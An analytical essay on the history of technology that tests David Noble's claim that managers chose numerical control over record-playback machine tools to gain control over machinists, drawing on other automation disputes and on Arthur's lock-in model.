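Some of the best evidence for the technical explanation comes from Noble himself. In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), he granted that the Air Force wanted parts that required four- and five-axis machining, which neither manual methods nor record-playback could do. An axis is a direction in which the tool or the workpiece can move or turn. A machinist can't control five of them at once, so record-playback would have nothing to record. Noble also accepted that NC promised larger savings on jigs and fixtures, the devices that guide a tool and hold a workpiece in place. Factories spent a lot of money making and storing them.

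The five-axis limit was perhaps less absolute than this suggests. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a five-axis mill to machine aircraft skins, and the toolmaker Giddings and Lewis offered one with record-playback. It would have recorded the movements of a machine following a template, rather than those of a machinist's hands. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's NC project for the Air Force, recommended the bid. But the companies switched the machine to a form of NC before it went into regular production, so nobody learned how well the recordings would have worked.

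Replaying a tape was also harder than its promoters expected, because the material, the temperature, the shape of the raw workpiece and the wear on the tool could all change between runs. Lawrence Peaslee, an engineer on General Electric's record-playback project, saw an advantage in recording a machinist's unconscious adjustments for wear, but those adjustments would be mistakes on a replay with a fresh tool. NC had much the same problem, since its programmers could not foresee the state of the tool or the casting either. NC tapes also needed tedious testing and correction at the machine, whereas a machinist making a recording could correct errors on the spot. Failed replays are therefore a weak reason for preferring NC.

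Noble countered these limits with an estimate that human machinists, and so record-playback, could handle more than 90% of metalworking applications. He gave the figure in passing and didn't explain how he arrived at it. It is plausible, because machinists were doing most of this work at the time. But it is an estimate of how many kinds of part could have been recorded, not how many would have been cheaper to make that way. A shop that needs only one or two copies of a part gains little from recording the first.

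Recording human motions for a machine to repeat did work for years in industrial robots, where Noble says record-playback "reigned supreme" until shortly before he wrote. This seems to count against the control explanation, because the managers who bought robots evidently did not mind that a person had to show the machine what to do. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) distinguishes the large movements that robots took over, as in welding and painting, from the fine motor skills of machinists. The person teaching a robot also didn't have to belong to a craft whose members were used to setting their own pace. The robot case supports the technical explanation if precision made the difference, and Noble's if the machinists' bargaining power did.

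### What the buyers objected to

Visitors to General Electric's demonstrations of record-playback in the late 1940s gave many technical reasons for not being interested. The system copied any error in the template it followed, and its motors added more errors in recording and replaying. It could not yet replay a tape faster than it had recorded it. Its two hundred or so electronic tubes looked too complicated for a shop floor, and some manufacturers saw no reason to record a template they could simply reuse. Harry Ankeney of Giddings and Lewis recalled "a mania for accuracy" among buyers, who wanted machines ten or twenty times as accurate as the best available.

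General Electric's engineers had ideas for fixing many of these faults. Lowell Holmes, who led the project, said the money ran out first, and around 1950 the company moved him to other work. The company had offered the system only to toolmakers, who were reluctant to make their own designs obsolete. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, believed the factories would have wanted it but never heard of it. The design was unfinished and had no rich backer, so it could easily have failed for these reasons alone.

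Noble's case for control rests largely on what people at General Electric told him. Earl Troup, who worked between the research and sales departments, said that record-playback left the machinist in charge of cutting speeds and output. NC gave that control to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" Orrin Livingston, a consulting engineer on both kinds of system, said managers liked NC because they could write down what they wanted without arguing. The witnesses were frank and had no obvious reason to invent this, but they were sellers describing their customers, in some cases nearly thirty years later.

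A remark by a visiting engineer from a machine-tool company has been treated as important evidence. He said that he wanted a machine to do what he said, not what he did. In 1979 Noble took this as a sign that the defects of record-playback were conceptual rather than technical, and that it failed to give managers control. In his book, Noble also allows another reading, that a recording can't outperform the machinist who makes it. The remark fits both readings, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

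Hostility to skilled labor at General Electric can explain why managers wanted automatic machines, but not why they chose one type over the other. Machinists helped lead a strike in 1946 that the company lost, and it started its automation project soon afterwards. But that project produced record-playback, which Palmer praised as a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists" because it would let the company fill the other jobs with cheaper operators. The important difference for the choice is that record-playback would have needed a skilled machinist again for every new part, and a union could have claimed that work for its members.

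It is also hard to separate control from cost. Bethlehem Steel asked General Electric for an automatic machine to grind steel rolls, complaining that the operators would finish only so many a day, whatever management wanted. The company wanted control because it wanted more rolls. Noble answered that a machine can raise output directly, by cutting faster, or indirectly, by overcoming workers' resistance. He argued that a historian who looks only at the profit cannot tell a machine that overcomes resistance from a gun in the hands of agents hired to break a union. The distinction is fair, but applying it requires evidence of what each buyer expected the machine to do, and Noble had little for the 1950s.

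Noble also wrote that he emphasized control "primarily because it is the aspect most often left out of such stories". That is a reasonable way to correct a one-sided literature, but it does not mean he found that control mattered most.

### The Air Force's money

The Air Force's role is much better documented. Noble calculates that the military spent at least $62 million between 1949 and 1959 on developing NC and getting industry to use it. Until 1953, Giddings and Lewis was the only toolmaker interested enough to invest its own money. In 1955 NC's promoters persuaded the Air Force to change its stockpile specifications from template-following machine tools to NC ones. Only one complete NC machine existed then, in a laboratory at MIT. The Air Force committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 of them in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn to use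 them. Toolmakers' spending on research and development rose eightfold between 1951 and 1957.

The market for NC appeared when the subsidy did, as the military explanation predicts, and the technical merits of NC can't account for that timing by themselves. The subsidy makes early adoption poor evidence that NC was cheaper, because the adopters weren't paying. It may also have given managers' wish for control more influence, because a contractor that could charge its costs to the government could afford the machine its managers liked, even if a cheaper one would have done the job.

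People working for the Air Force disagreed about the design, however. Edwards argued in 1951 that recording motions would probably be much cheaper than computing thousands of digital commands a minute, and he accused the MIT team of failing to compare the methods objectively. He lost the argument, partly because complicated aircraft parts were needed and perhaps also because MIT's engineers, few of whom had any experience of machining, were enthusiastic about computers. Reintjes (1991) took part in many of the MIT program's most important decisions and told its story in *Numerical Control Making a New Technology*. His account is good evidence of what the engineers were trying to do, but weaker evidence of why factory managers bought the result.

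Japan comes close to a test of the military explanation, because its toolmakers designed their machines mainly for small and medium-sized manufacturers. American NC machines used closed-loop control, in which sensors measured the tool's actual position so the controller could correct errors. Japanese makers left out these expensive sensors and used open-loop control, in which the controller doesn't check that the tool has moved as instructed. Boustan and colleagues write that these machines were at first too imprecise for aircraft, but they were much cheaper and good enough for other industries. By 1972, according to Noble, 90% of Japanese machines were open-loop. By 1981 Japan supplied more than 60% of the world market for computer-controlled lathes, and the United States about 10%.

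This supports Noble's claim that the Air Force steered American industry toward an unnecessarily expensive version of NC. The United States had a cheaper option of its own, a simple open-loop system designed by Albert Gallatin Thomas, an inventor from Virginia. It included a device that let a machine shop make its own tapes in about half an hour. Thomas had little money and no military support, and his system never reached commercial use.

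Japan also shows that a large military buyer wasn't necessary for manufacturers to choose NC over record-playback. But Japan's choice was not independent of the American one, because its toolmakers were improving on technology licensed from American firms, with encouragement from Japan's trade ministry. *Learning and path-dependence in the diffusion of innovations* (Mazzoleni, 1997) attributes the spread of different NC designs in the two countries to learning and path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. If that is right, American toolmakers' early experience with aircraft companies could have kept them building costly machines even when other customers wanted something simpler.

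### NC in small workshops

If NC served mainly to give the managers of large companies control over their machinists, small workshops should have had little use for it. B. Kuttner, president of a Michigan manufacturer called Computer Tool and Die Systems, raised this objection in The New York Review of Books in December 1984. He cited an estimate from the toolmakers' trade association that about 90% of NC machines were in job shops, which make parts to order. Nine in ten firms in the business had fewer than fifty employees. He said they bought NC because it was a practical way to make batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. Hand work was still economical for smaller batches, and special-purpose machines were economical for larger ones. Kuttner had never seen a shop change over to NC successfully without an experienced machinist in control.

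James Fallows, the journalist who had reviewed Noble's book for the magazine, replied with figures from a 1983 survey of metalworking equipment. Plants with more than 100 employees held 60% of the NC machines, which leaves at most 40% for small firms. This contradicts Kuttner, who had made it clear that by "job shops" he meant small companies. Some of the disagreement may come from the term, since a large factory can contain several job shops.

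Later evidence also suggests that small firms were slow to adopt computer control. The Los Angeles Times' *Greater Use of Automation in Industry Urged* reported in 1988 that computers controlled just 11% of the machine tools in American metalworking, and that more than half of the plants had no such machines at all. Kelley and Brooks, in *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms*, analyzed a 1987 national survey to see what held firms back. Small firms were less able to absorb the mistakes and lost time that came with learning a new technology. They were more likely to adopt it if they had good connections to outsiders they could learn from, such as equipment sellers, customers and trade associations.

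Even so, Fallows's figures support Kuttner's case more than Fallows noticed. The plants with more than 100 employees also held 60% of all machine tools, so by 1983 NC was no more concentrated in large plants than machine tools in general. The owner of a workshop with ten employees probably didn't buy an NC machine to take the planning of work away from them. This is decent evidence that cost and usefulness drove the spread of NC by the 1980s.

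It is much weaker evidence about the 1950s, when NC machines were so expensive that, as Fallows noted, companies used them only with Air Force subsidies. It also can't show that small shops preferred NC to record-playback. By the time they could afford automatic machines, nobody was offering record-playback, so they had to choose between NC and hand work.

### Did managers get the control they wanted?

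Fallows admired Noble's history but rejected what he saw as its implication, that NC almost inevitably oppresses and "deskills" workers. But Noble had argued in his 1979 essay that deskilling had on the whole failed. Tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained errors, so somebody who understood machining had to keep intervening. Many companies at first put unskilled people on the machines, but soon upgraded the job because a crash could wreck very expensive equipment.

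Operators also kept some control over the pace. They could turn a dial that overrode the programmed feed rate, the speed at which the tool moves through the metal. Noble often found these dials set at 70% or 80% throughout a shop, a habit known in some places as the "70 percent syndrome". Some managers responded by programming the machines at 130% of the proper rate, so that an operator who chose 70% would still run at 91%. Others locked the dials, and then had trouble finishing parts because operators could no longer make necessary adjustments.

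Noble could still be right about managers' motives, since people often buy things that fail to do what they hoped. But the managers' disappointment counts against the idea that NC itself moved power to management. Noble compared two factories that made similar products with the same types of computer numerical control (CNC) machine, which has a computer built into its controller. The machines worked in both factories, but managers at General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, did not let operators edit the programs and often locked the controls. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, operators routinely rewrote the programs to suit themselves. Their powerful union had negotiated a say in new technology.

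The comparison suggests that American managers often restricted programming by choice. Two shop managers in Connecticut gave Noble several technical reasons why their operators couldn't write programs. After he answered each one, the managers admitted that they didn't want operators to write them. Noble also describes an American experiment in which machine operators worked without foremen or a punch clock and received some training in programming. Morale improved and the workers produced less scrap, but the company ended the experiment after a few years. The company said that extending the participants' bonus to other workers would be too expensive, while the union's representative said that the company was losing control of the workforce. These cases are better evidence of a wish for control than the recollections of the General Electric demonstrations, but they concern how managers used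 NC after choosing it.

Researchers who studied more factories found no general trend toward less skilled work. Jones's *Destruction or redistribution of engineering skills?* (1982) challenged the Marxist view that deskilling follows from a general law of capitalism. In 1986 the management researcher Maryellen Kelley reviewed case studies from several countries and found that neither deskilling nor upgrading dominated. Much depended on the form of the technology, labor relations, unexpected technical problems and how each company had organized work before. Burnes's *New technology and job design* (1988), a three-year study of nine engineering companies, reached a similar conclusion and stressed managers' values and competence. *The Effect of New Technology in the Engineering Industry* (Wilson and Buchanan, 1988) found that CNC had both good and bad effects on the use of skill in three companies.

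In *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation* (1989), Kelley examined who programmed the machines and found that white-collar and blue-collar workers shared control of them. Her national survey of production managers, reported in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990), showed that machinists tended to have the best opportunities to take on programming in small plants owned by small firms. Kuttner therefore seems to have been right about who ran the machines in small shops, though he overestimated how many machines they had.

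Some evidence supports the other side. In 1984 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reported that, in the firms it had visited, operating an NC machine was less challenging than operating a conventional one. But Keefe (1991), in *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, traced 57 machining jobs through thirty years of NC and found that average skill had fallen by 1% or not changed significantly, depending on the measure. An average can hide losses in some jobs offset by gains in others. Official job grades can also mislead, because Noble found companies that put their most skilled people on NC machines while keeping the lower grade on paper. Still, a large, general loss of skill should have appeared within thirty years.

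### Jobs, productivity and union members

A trade can keep its skills and still lose many of its jobs. Boustan and colleagues estimated how CNC affected employment and productivity in American metalworking from about 1970 until just before the 2008 recession. They used the mix of tools that each of seven industries owned in 1958, before the technology spread, and how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exporters later switched each type of tool to computer control. They couldn't simply compare companies that bought the machines with companies that didn't, because whatever led a company to buy them might also have affected its workforce.

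An industry's exposure to CNC is the average of these switches, weighted by its original mix of tools. If an industry's tools in 1958 were half lathes and half grinding machines by value, and CNC later made up 80% of the lathes and 20% of the grinding machines exported, its exposure would be 50%. The measure depends on old equipment and foreign engineering, so it should reflect little of what American managers thought of their machinists.

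Ten percentage points more exposure, roughly the gap between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990, was associated with about 9% more value added per worker and 11% fewer production workers. Total employment in an industry also fell, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. In local labor markets, new jobs in other manufacturing and in trade offset those lost in metalworking. Employment fell by between 14% and 21% among people with no education beyond high school and rose by about 19% among college graduates, although this increase disappears if precision mechanisms, the most exposed industry, is left out.

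Two of the results bear on the balance of power between companies and workers. Workers' share of the value they produced fell by 1.6 points for every ten points of exposure, as expected if CNC had greatly weakened their bargaining position, but the effect vanished once the economists allowed for imports or changes in the makeup of the workforce. Non-union employment fell by about 15% for every ten points of exposure, while union employment showed no relationship to exposure. If companies had used CNC mainly to get rid of organized machinists, union members should have borne the job losses.

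The union result is less damaging to Noble's argument than it looks. The economists couldn't tell whether unions slowed the adoption of CNC or accepted it in return for job guarantees, though they suspect the second. When General Motors planned to bring CNC machines into its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984, the union negotiated buyouts and guarantees instead of opposing the machines. A company can also keep a machinist on the payroll while taking away his authority over the work, and Noble was writing mainly about authority.

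The productivity gain is harder for him to explain away. By the time CNC spread widely, companies had a good economic reason to buy it, whatever else they hoped to get from it. But the study measures the effect of replacing hand-operated tools, so it can't show what a similar investment in record-playback would have achieved.

### How much of Noble's thesis survives

Noble's more modest claim, that engineers had another promising way to automate ordinary machining and their backers dropped it before anyone had paid to finish it, is well supported. Managers' wish for control was probably one of the reasons. But Noble went beyond his evidence when he wrote that those in power abandoned record-playback "precisely because" it was rooted in workers' knowledge and power. Air Force funding better explains when NC reached American factories and why it was so expensive, and cheaper computers better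 explain its later spread to small shops. Who controlled the machines after that depended heavily on the managers and unions in each plant.

Records from the 1950s of why companies bought NC machines, especially those bought without a subsidy to make simple parts, would help to settle how much managers' wish for control mattered. They would need careful reading, because Noble found that people who wanted a machine could usually produce an economic justification for it, and that companies rarely checked afterwards whether it had been correct. The Air Force had also destroyed vital records before he began his research.

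It would be more informative to compare plants that made similar parts and paid for their own machines but had different histories of conflict with machinists. Even this would mostly show which plants automated, since few ever had the chance to buy record-playback. Britain may be the best place to look. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, found six record-playback machines in use there, all of them jig borers, which drill very accurately placed holes. Their machinists had kept control of the work and their old rates of pay. Noble's explanation would be much stronger if the owners' records showed that these machines made parts as cheaply as NC, and that other firms still chose not to buy such machines.

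## What do other automation disputes show about who chooses the design?

Few factories had a chance to buy record-playback, so the machine-tool contest can't show how often managers' wish for control decides a design. Other disputes allow better comparisons, because both designs went into production or two plants used the same machine differently. If managers' wish for control usually decides the design, employers should get the designs they want, and workers should lose authority once the machines arrive.

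### The self-acting mule

A spinning mule draws out and twists cotton into yarn on hundreds of spindles mounted on a moving carriage. On early mules an engine did part of the work, but a spinner still had to push the carriage back and wind the yarn. Spinners were skilled, well paid and organized. Parliament legalized unions in 1824, and the spinners struck that year and the next. Mill owners hired the engineer Richard Roberts to build a mule that moved its own carriage, and he patented it in 1825. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) shows that spinners' wages had not risen beforehand. Rising pay therefore doesn't explain the timing well.

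Andrew Ure, who championed the factory system, was wrong to call the new spinning mule "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes", according to research by the economic historian William Lazonick that MacKenzie (1984) discusses in *Marx and the Machine*. In Lancashire, skilled men kept the main spinning jobs as "minders" of the new mules. They built a strong union, won standard wage lists and held on to a fair degree of control over their work. Some spinners did lose out, since wages on the older mules fell and the new jobs paid less.

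Workers' resistance explains part of this. Lazonick found that employers also needed the minders to manage the "piecers", assistants who joined broken threads. Keeping the minders affected the machine's design. On the most automatic mules that engineers could build, a careless operator's tangles could be hidden inside the wound yarn. Employers did better with slightly less automatic ones, on which inattention broke several hundred threads at once (a "sawney") and reduced the minder's piecework earnings. Employers could therefore control the skilled minder through his piecework pay and had no need to replace him. MacKenzie concludes that, in general, employers pursue profit, and that neither deskilling nor close supervision is always the best way to get it.

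Ring spinning, a different method, later came to New England with the same promise to curb "obstreperous" workers, who by then were the minders of self-acting mules. Lancashire's owners chose to keep their mules. Lazonick accepts that wages and other costs influenced both choices but argues that their effect depended on how each region's workforce was organized.

The mule may be an unusual case, but there is also evidence on strikes in general. Aurich and Dittmar collected more than 500 reports of strikes in The Times between 1790 and 1849 and compared them with English patents by industry and year. One additional report was associated with 1.2% more patents across all industries and 2.3% more in textiles. After 1824, each report in textiles was associated with a further 7.6% rise. The relationship holds after allowing for each industry's wages and output, and textile patents shifted toward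 tasks whose workers had not formed unions. This is good evidence that conflict influenced what inventors worked on. It is weaker evidence of what factories bought, because many patents never led to a working machine, and the relationship disappears among the top 5% of textile patents by quality.

Strikes may mostly have affected the timing of inventions. One observer wrote in 1836 that ingenious men had been trying to mechanize the work for twenty-four years, and had tried hardest when manufacturers faced a strike. If so, somebody would probably have built a self-acting mule even without the strike of 1824, but later.

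Conflict could also make a technology look inevitable in hindsight. *Technology in the Industrial Revolution* describes several cases in nineteenth-century Britain where unrest led manufacturers to adopt steam power. Steam power began to show the advantages usually given as the reason for its adoption only after they had adopted it. A machine's later efficiency is therefore weak evidence of why its first buyers wanted it.

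### A foundry and a composing room

In the 1880s, new machinery at Cyrus McCormick II's farm-machinery plant in Chicago gave him more control over his workers but raised his costs. McCormick was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders, and he installed pneumatic molding machines that unskilled men could run. In the account that MacKenzie takes from Langdon Winner, the machines made worse castings than the old process, at higher cost. McCormick abandoned them after three years, by which time he had destroyed the union.

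No other case in this literature fits the control thesis as well. The best rival explanation is that McCormick expected the machines to work well and was disappointed, as buyers of new equipment often are. The more expensive process lasted only three years, which is consistent with both explanations. His estimates before the purchase might show which is right, as might his reasons for keeping the machines that long.

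In British printing, the machine that workers preferred, the Linotype, became the standard. Late in the nineteenth century, employers wanted to do without the well-paid men who set type by hand. The Hattersley machine split typesetting into separate jobs, some of which employers could give to low-paid boys or girls. The London Society of Compositors favored the Linotype because it kept the work together. The union also campaigned successfully to keep women out of the composing room. Cynthia Cockburn, who studied the dispute, concluded that technology can reflect men's power as well as employers' power.

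The Linotype also had an advantage unrelated to the union. It cast each line from molten metal, so nobody had to sort used type back into its compartments. American newspapers, where the London compositors had no say, adopted it too. The union preferred the process that was also cheaper, so the case can't show that its preference was decisive.

### Did factories arise for control or for efficiency?

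In the debate over why people came to work under bosses in factories, the rival designs are ways of organizing work. Before factories, merchants supplied materials to families who spun and wove at home, an arrangement called putting-out. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin argued that factories replaced putting-out because owners could supervise workers, impose regular hours and stop them from stealing materials, and that none of this made factories technically superior. The historian David Landes replied in 1986, and Berg (1988) compares their answers in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*.

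A technically superior method produces more from the same inputs, including labor. Suppose a weaver at home makes 20 yards of cloth in a 40-hour week. A factory owner then gets him to work 60 hours for the same weekly pay, and he makes 30 yards. The owner's labor cost per yard falls by a third, but an hour of work produces no more cloth than before. On Marglin's account, factories could outcompete home weaving this way without being technically superior.

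Landes accepted that owners wanted control, but he argued that home production was so cheap that only powered machinery could beat it. What made the factory succeed was "not the wish, but the muscle". Some years before Marglin wrote, the economist Paul Samuelson had asked why, if capitalists contribute nothing, workers don't hire the equipment and sell the goods themselves. Berg's history suggests a partial answer. Many home workers were in debt to the merchant who supplied them, so they couldn't easily buy materials or sell their goods elsewhere.

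The historian Richard Hills, cited by Berg, thought families could have used the water frame, a spinning machine that Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, at home. He pointed out that the patented machine was small and turned by a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins very well. Landes, however, wrote that the frame ran on external power in factories from the start. Arkwright's partnership licensed it only in units of a thousand spindles, which made sense only in a water-powered mill. Hills suspected the partners feared that cottagers would copy the machine and ignore the patent. By the time Arkwright lost the patent in 1785, nobody thought of using the technique on a small scale.

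If Hills was right, owners chose the factory version partly for control, though more over imitators than over workers. But his account of the motive is a guess, and a museum replica can't show that home spinners would have matched a mill's costs. The spinning jenny shows that a domestic machine could at least compete for a while. Cottagers used small jennies with 12 to 16 spindles for years, alongside workshops with much larger ones, until factory spinning displaced them.

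Berg faults Marglin for concentrating on supervision and neglecting machines, which raised output far more and gave owners more control over the pace of work. Berg also faults Landes for treating the factory as the logical outcome of technology, when putting-out, workshops and factories coexisted in many combinations. Which one prevailed depended heavily on the supply of labor. In Yorkshire's West Riding, where farming arrangements limited that supply, independent artisans lasted well into the nineteenth century. In the East Midlands, where knitters were plentiful, merchants could exploit them under the same putting-out system.

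Power can also help make a method cheap. Berg quotes an eighteenth-century description of a Birmingham man stamping buttons while a child put each one in place and took it away. Together they made at least twice as many as the man could alone. He earned 14 to 18 pence a day and the child 1 or 2, so at the midpoints of those ranges the labor cost of a button fell by about 45%. The saving was so large because employers could pay a child about a tenth of a man's wage, though Landes could still fairly count it as efficiency.

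### The same machines in Lynn and Kongsberg

General Electric's plant in Lynn and the Kongsberg weapons factory come closer to a controlled comparison. They used the same types of CNC machine, but their operators had very different rights over them. Both had about the same number of employees and made aircraft parts and turbines for military and commercial customers, though Kongsberg's machines came mostly from Europe and Lynn's from Japan.

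At Kongsberg, every operator learned programming. They changed the order of cuts, added or removed steps, and sometimes restructured a whole program. When they were satisfied, they pressed a button to make a corrected tape, which a programmer approved and filed for the next batch. Programmers still wrote most of the programs for complex aircraft parts. One programmer told Noble he didn't mind operators changing the programs, because "the operator knows best".

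Noble thought Lynn's ban on operators editing programs cost the company money, because operators could not correct faulty programs and a problem on the evening or night shift could stop a machine until morning. Managers feared losing control of the shop floor, but they also wanted to protect a tidy system of job grades and wages. Noble's argument would be stronger with figures for output and scrap at both plants.

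The Norwegian practice grew out of a deliberate union effort. In 1971 the Iron and Metalworkers' Union hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center to study the new systems without management's involvement. The work led to textbooks for shop stewards, formal agreements on the union's right to take part in decisions about technology, and a new post of "data shop steward". At Kongsberg this steward examined each new system, for example for features that could monitor individual workers, and a colleague's job was to make sure he didn't drift toward the technicians' or managers' point of view. Norwegian law gave unions a right to information, but the law alone can't explain the practice at Kongsberg, which Noble considered unusual even for Norway.

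General Electric had tried something similar in the Pilot Program at Lynn, the experiment without foremen mentioned earlier, whose records Noble later examined in detail. The program began in 1968, when numerically controlled lathes had become a bottleneck. It started with 21 operators on seven machines and a 10% bonus, and in 1971 the company extended it to about sixty people. R. D. Grimes, a General Motors vice president who visited in 1972, reported less scrap, no grievances and no bottleneck, though absenteeism was rising. General Electric's figures showed no improvement in quality or in the use of the machines. The union objected that the company's measure did not account for new parts, short runs and bad scheduling. The two sides had never agreed on baseline figures, so nobody can now say who was right.

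In 1971 Don Sorenson, a manager at head office, questioned the long-range implications of "delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees, especially in a unionized plant" and asked whether the company was paying too much. The union wanted the program extended to conventional machines, and union branches at other General Electric plants were taking an interest in it. The company ended the program in 1975.

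Noble concluded that managers were defending their power. The company cited the cost of extending a bonus that had reached 16% for some workers. Cost explains the refusal to expand about as well as Noble's account does, but it is a less convincing reason for bringing back the foremen. One participant recalled that some of the men would have given up the bonus to keep the foremen out. This is only one person's recollection, but it bears directly on the foremen's return, where the two explanations differ.

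### Programming returns to the machine

Factors other than a powerful union could also give operators control of programming. In the early 1980s, the sociologist Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared factories using CNC in Britain and West Germany. German companies involved operators in programming more often than British companies, which more often gave it to a separate office. Many German programmers had also trained as craftsmen first. Company size and batch size also affected who did the programming.

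Training is a good explanation for the national difference. Germany's apprenticeships produced many workers who could learn programming quickly, so firms could leave programming on the shop floor at little expense. A British manager without such workers might have set up a programming office even if he had no wish to weaken anybody. But earlier managers and governments had helped decide how many apprentices Britain trained.

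Then toolmakers began to sell controls designed for programming at the machine. The Japanese company Yamazaki Mazak introduced one of the best known, Mazatrol, in 1981. With a conversational control like this, the operator answers on-screen questions about the material, shape and dimensions instead of writing code, and the controller calculates the tool's path. This restored part of what record-playback had offered, since the person cutting the part could also prepare the program. Unlike with record-playback, he didn't have to make the first part by hand.

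Cheaper computing made such controls practical, and they suited small workshops that couldn't afford a programming department. In this case, commercial demand brought about what General Electric's managers had resisted. But machinists did not regain everything, because software took over some calculations that had been part of their skill, and an employer could still reserve the programming for a supervisor.

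### Two attempts to design for workers

At Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer planning job cuts, union representatives proposed their own products. They asked outside experts and then the workforce what the company could make with its skills and equipment. Their 1976 plan contained about 150 ideas, including heat pumps, kidney machines, a hybrid engine and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. According to MacKenzie, the workers wanted to move from military to "socially useful" products and to make them in ways that reversed deskilling.

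Management rejected the plan, saying the company's business was aerospace. Supporters built a few prototypes, including the road-rail vehicle, and the plan influenced workshops that the Greater London Council funded in the 1980s. The plan didn't spread through industry because the workers didn't control the company's investment or any other large source of money, and they got little practical help from the Labour government or national union leaders.

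That doesn't prove that managers turned down profitable products to keep control. Lucas was used to making small numbers of expensive aircraft parts, so its heat pumps might have been expensive too. Other companies later sold heat pumps and hybrid vehicles in large numbers, so the workers had picked some promising technologies. But those sales are weak evidence of what Lucas could have earned in the 1970s.

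In the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and Swedish and Danish researchers tried to design a system themselves, whereas unions such as Kongsberg's could object to features of systems that others had designed. They wanted computer tools that relied on typographers' skills to lay out newspaper pages and handle images. Since suitable equipment barely existed, the typographers tried out their ideas on simple mock-ups before anyone wrote the software. The Swedish state-owned company Liber used the results in a system called TIPS, which the newspaper Aftonbladet tested.

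TIPS never sold widely. Desktop publishing arrived in the mid-1980s and soon let people without a typographer's training lay out pages on ordinary personal computers. TIPS seems more likely to have lost to a cheap, general-purpose product than to have been suppressed by employers. UTOPIA's methods did much better than its product. Designers in many countries adopted mock-ups and joint design sessions with users, calling the approach participatory design. These methods probably spread partly because a company can use them without giving a union any say over the result.

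### When control decides, and how often

Managers' preference for control seems to decide a design mainly while someone can afford the extra cost. McCormick could afford three years of bad castings, and in the 1950s the Air Force paid its contractors' bills. Small workshops competing for orders were less able to afford such preferences, and they were natural customers for conversational controls. But price competition doesn't reliably favor workers. It also helped factories displace cottage spinners and desktop publishing displace typographers.

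Unions did best if they were already strong when a machine arrived and employers still needed their members. Even then, they mostly changed who ran the machine and on what terms. They less often chose among designs, and creating a new one was harder still because it took money to develop and customers to buy it. Laws helped most when workers were also organized, as in Norway, where union stewards could use a legal right to information.

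These cases can't show how often control decides the choice of design, because historians didn't pick them at random. Noble wrote in 2010 that he had intended his book to contribute to the labor movement by showing workers that they could reshape the new technologies. That aim affected which story he looked for, though it is no reason to distrust his documents. Suppose control decided 5 of every 100 choices between designs, and historians wrote about all 5 of those but only 5 of the others. Half of the published cases would then support the control thesis.

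Lost alternatives can also look better than they were. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin collected examples of flexible craft industries that might have become alternatives to mass production. Berg found most of them less attractive than they first appeared. Large manufacturers dominated Birmingham's small firms, Sheffield's independent "little masters" multiplied when trade was bad, and Philadelphia's textile firms went bankrupt at a high rate. A design that hardly anyone used, such as record-playback, is even easier to idealize because it has no long history of breakdowns and disappointed customers.

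There is also a bias toward seeing designs as inevitable. MacKenzie points out that people who have chosen a design have an interest in calling it technically necessary. Engineers can get so used to one method that they stop seeing alternatives, and an idea that nobody funded may leave no records for a historian to find.

Fixing the sample before looking at the outcomes is a fairer way to measure the role of conflict. Maryellen Kelley did this for programming in her national survey, and Aurich and Dittmar did it for patents and strikes. Aurich and Dittmar found that patents rose by a percent or two for each strike report over their whole period, much less than the story of the self-acting mule would suggest.

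## How does an early choice of design become hard to reverse?

The rails on more than half of the world's railway routes are 4 feet 8.5 inches apart. George Stephenson, the English engineer who built the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, had worked with that gauge on a coal tramway near Newcastle and kept it. His rivals for the Liverpool contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. The economic historian Douglas Puffert notes in *Path Dependence* that most engineers have favored a wider gauge than Stephenson's. But new lines had to connect with existing ones, so their builders nearly always used the same gauge as neighboring lines, and Stephenson's gauge remained in use after all of his equipment was gone.

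An early design can persist when it has increasing returns to adoption, meaning that it becomes more valuable to the next user as more people adopt it. Its early lead then tends to grow, because makers may learn to build it better and more cheaply, or users may benefit from being compatible with one another.

### How three orders can decide a market

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). He published the standard version in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

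Suppose buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, to replace an obsolete machine with one of two designs, A or B. Half of them are type R, who value A at 10 and B at 8 when nobody uses either. The other half are type S, who value A at 8 and B at 10. Each adopter of a design adds 1 to its value for later buyers.

At first, all buyers choose their favorite. If A already has *a* adopters and B has *b*, an R buyer gets 10 + *a* from A and 8 + *b* from B, and so prefers B once B leads by more than two adopters. Likewise, an S buyer prefers A once A leads by more than two. From then on, both types choose the leading design, and each order lengthens its lead. If indifferent buyers stick with their original favorite, the market reaches this point after nine orders on average. Someone who knew every buyer's tastes but not their order of arrival could predict that one design would take over, but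 would have only an even chance of guessing which.

Now let a subsidized buyer place the first three orders, all for B. The next R buyer values A at 10 and B at 11, and an S buyer values A at 8 and B at 13. Both choose B, and so does everyone after them, although the buyers' tastes haven't changed. Even one or two early orders would improve B's chances a good deal:

| Early orders for B | Value of A to the next R buyer | Value of B to the next R buyer | Chance that B takes the market |
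|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 83% |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 100% |

Reversing the outcome soon becomes expensive. Just after the three orders, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade an R buyer to choose A. After twenty more people have bought B, the subsidy would have to exceed 21. Arthur concluded that small subsidies can't revive a design that has fallen far behind, and that large ones may drive out the leader instead of keeping both designs in use.

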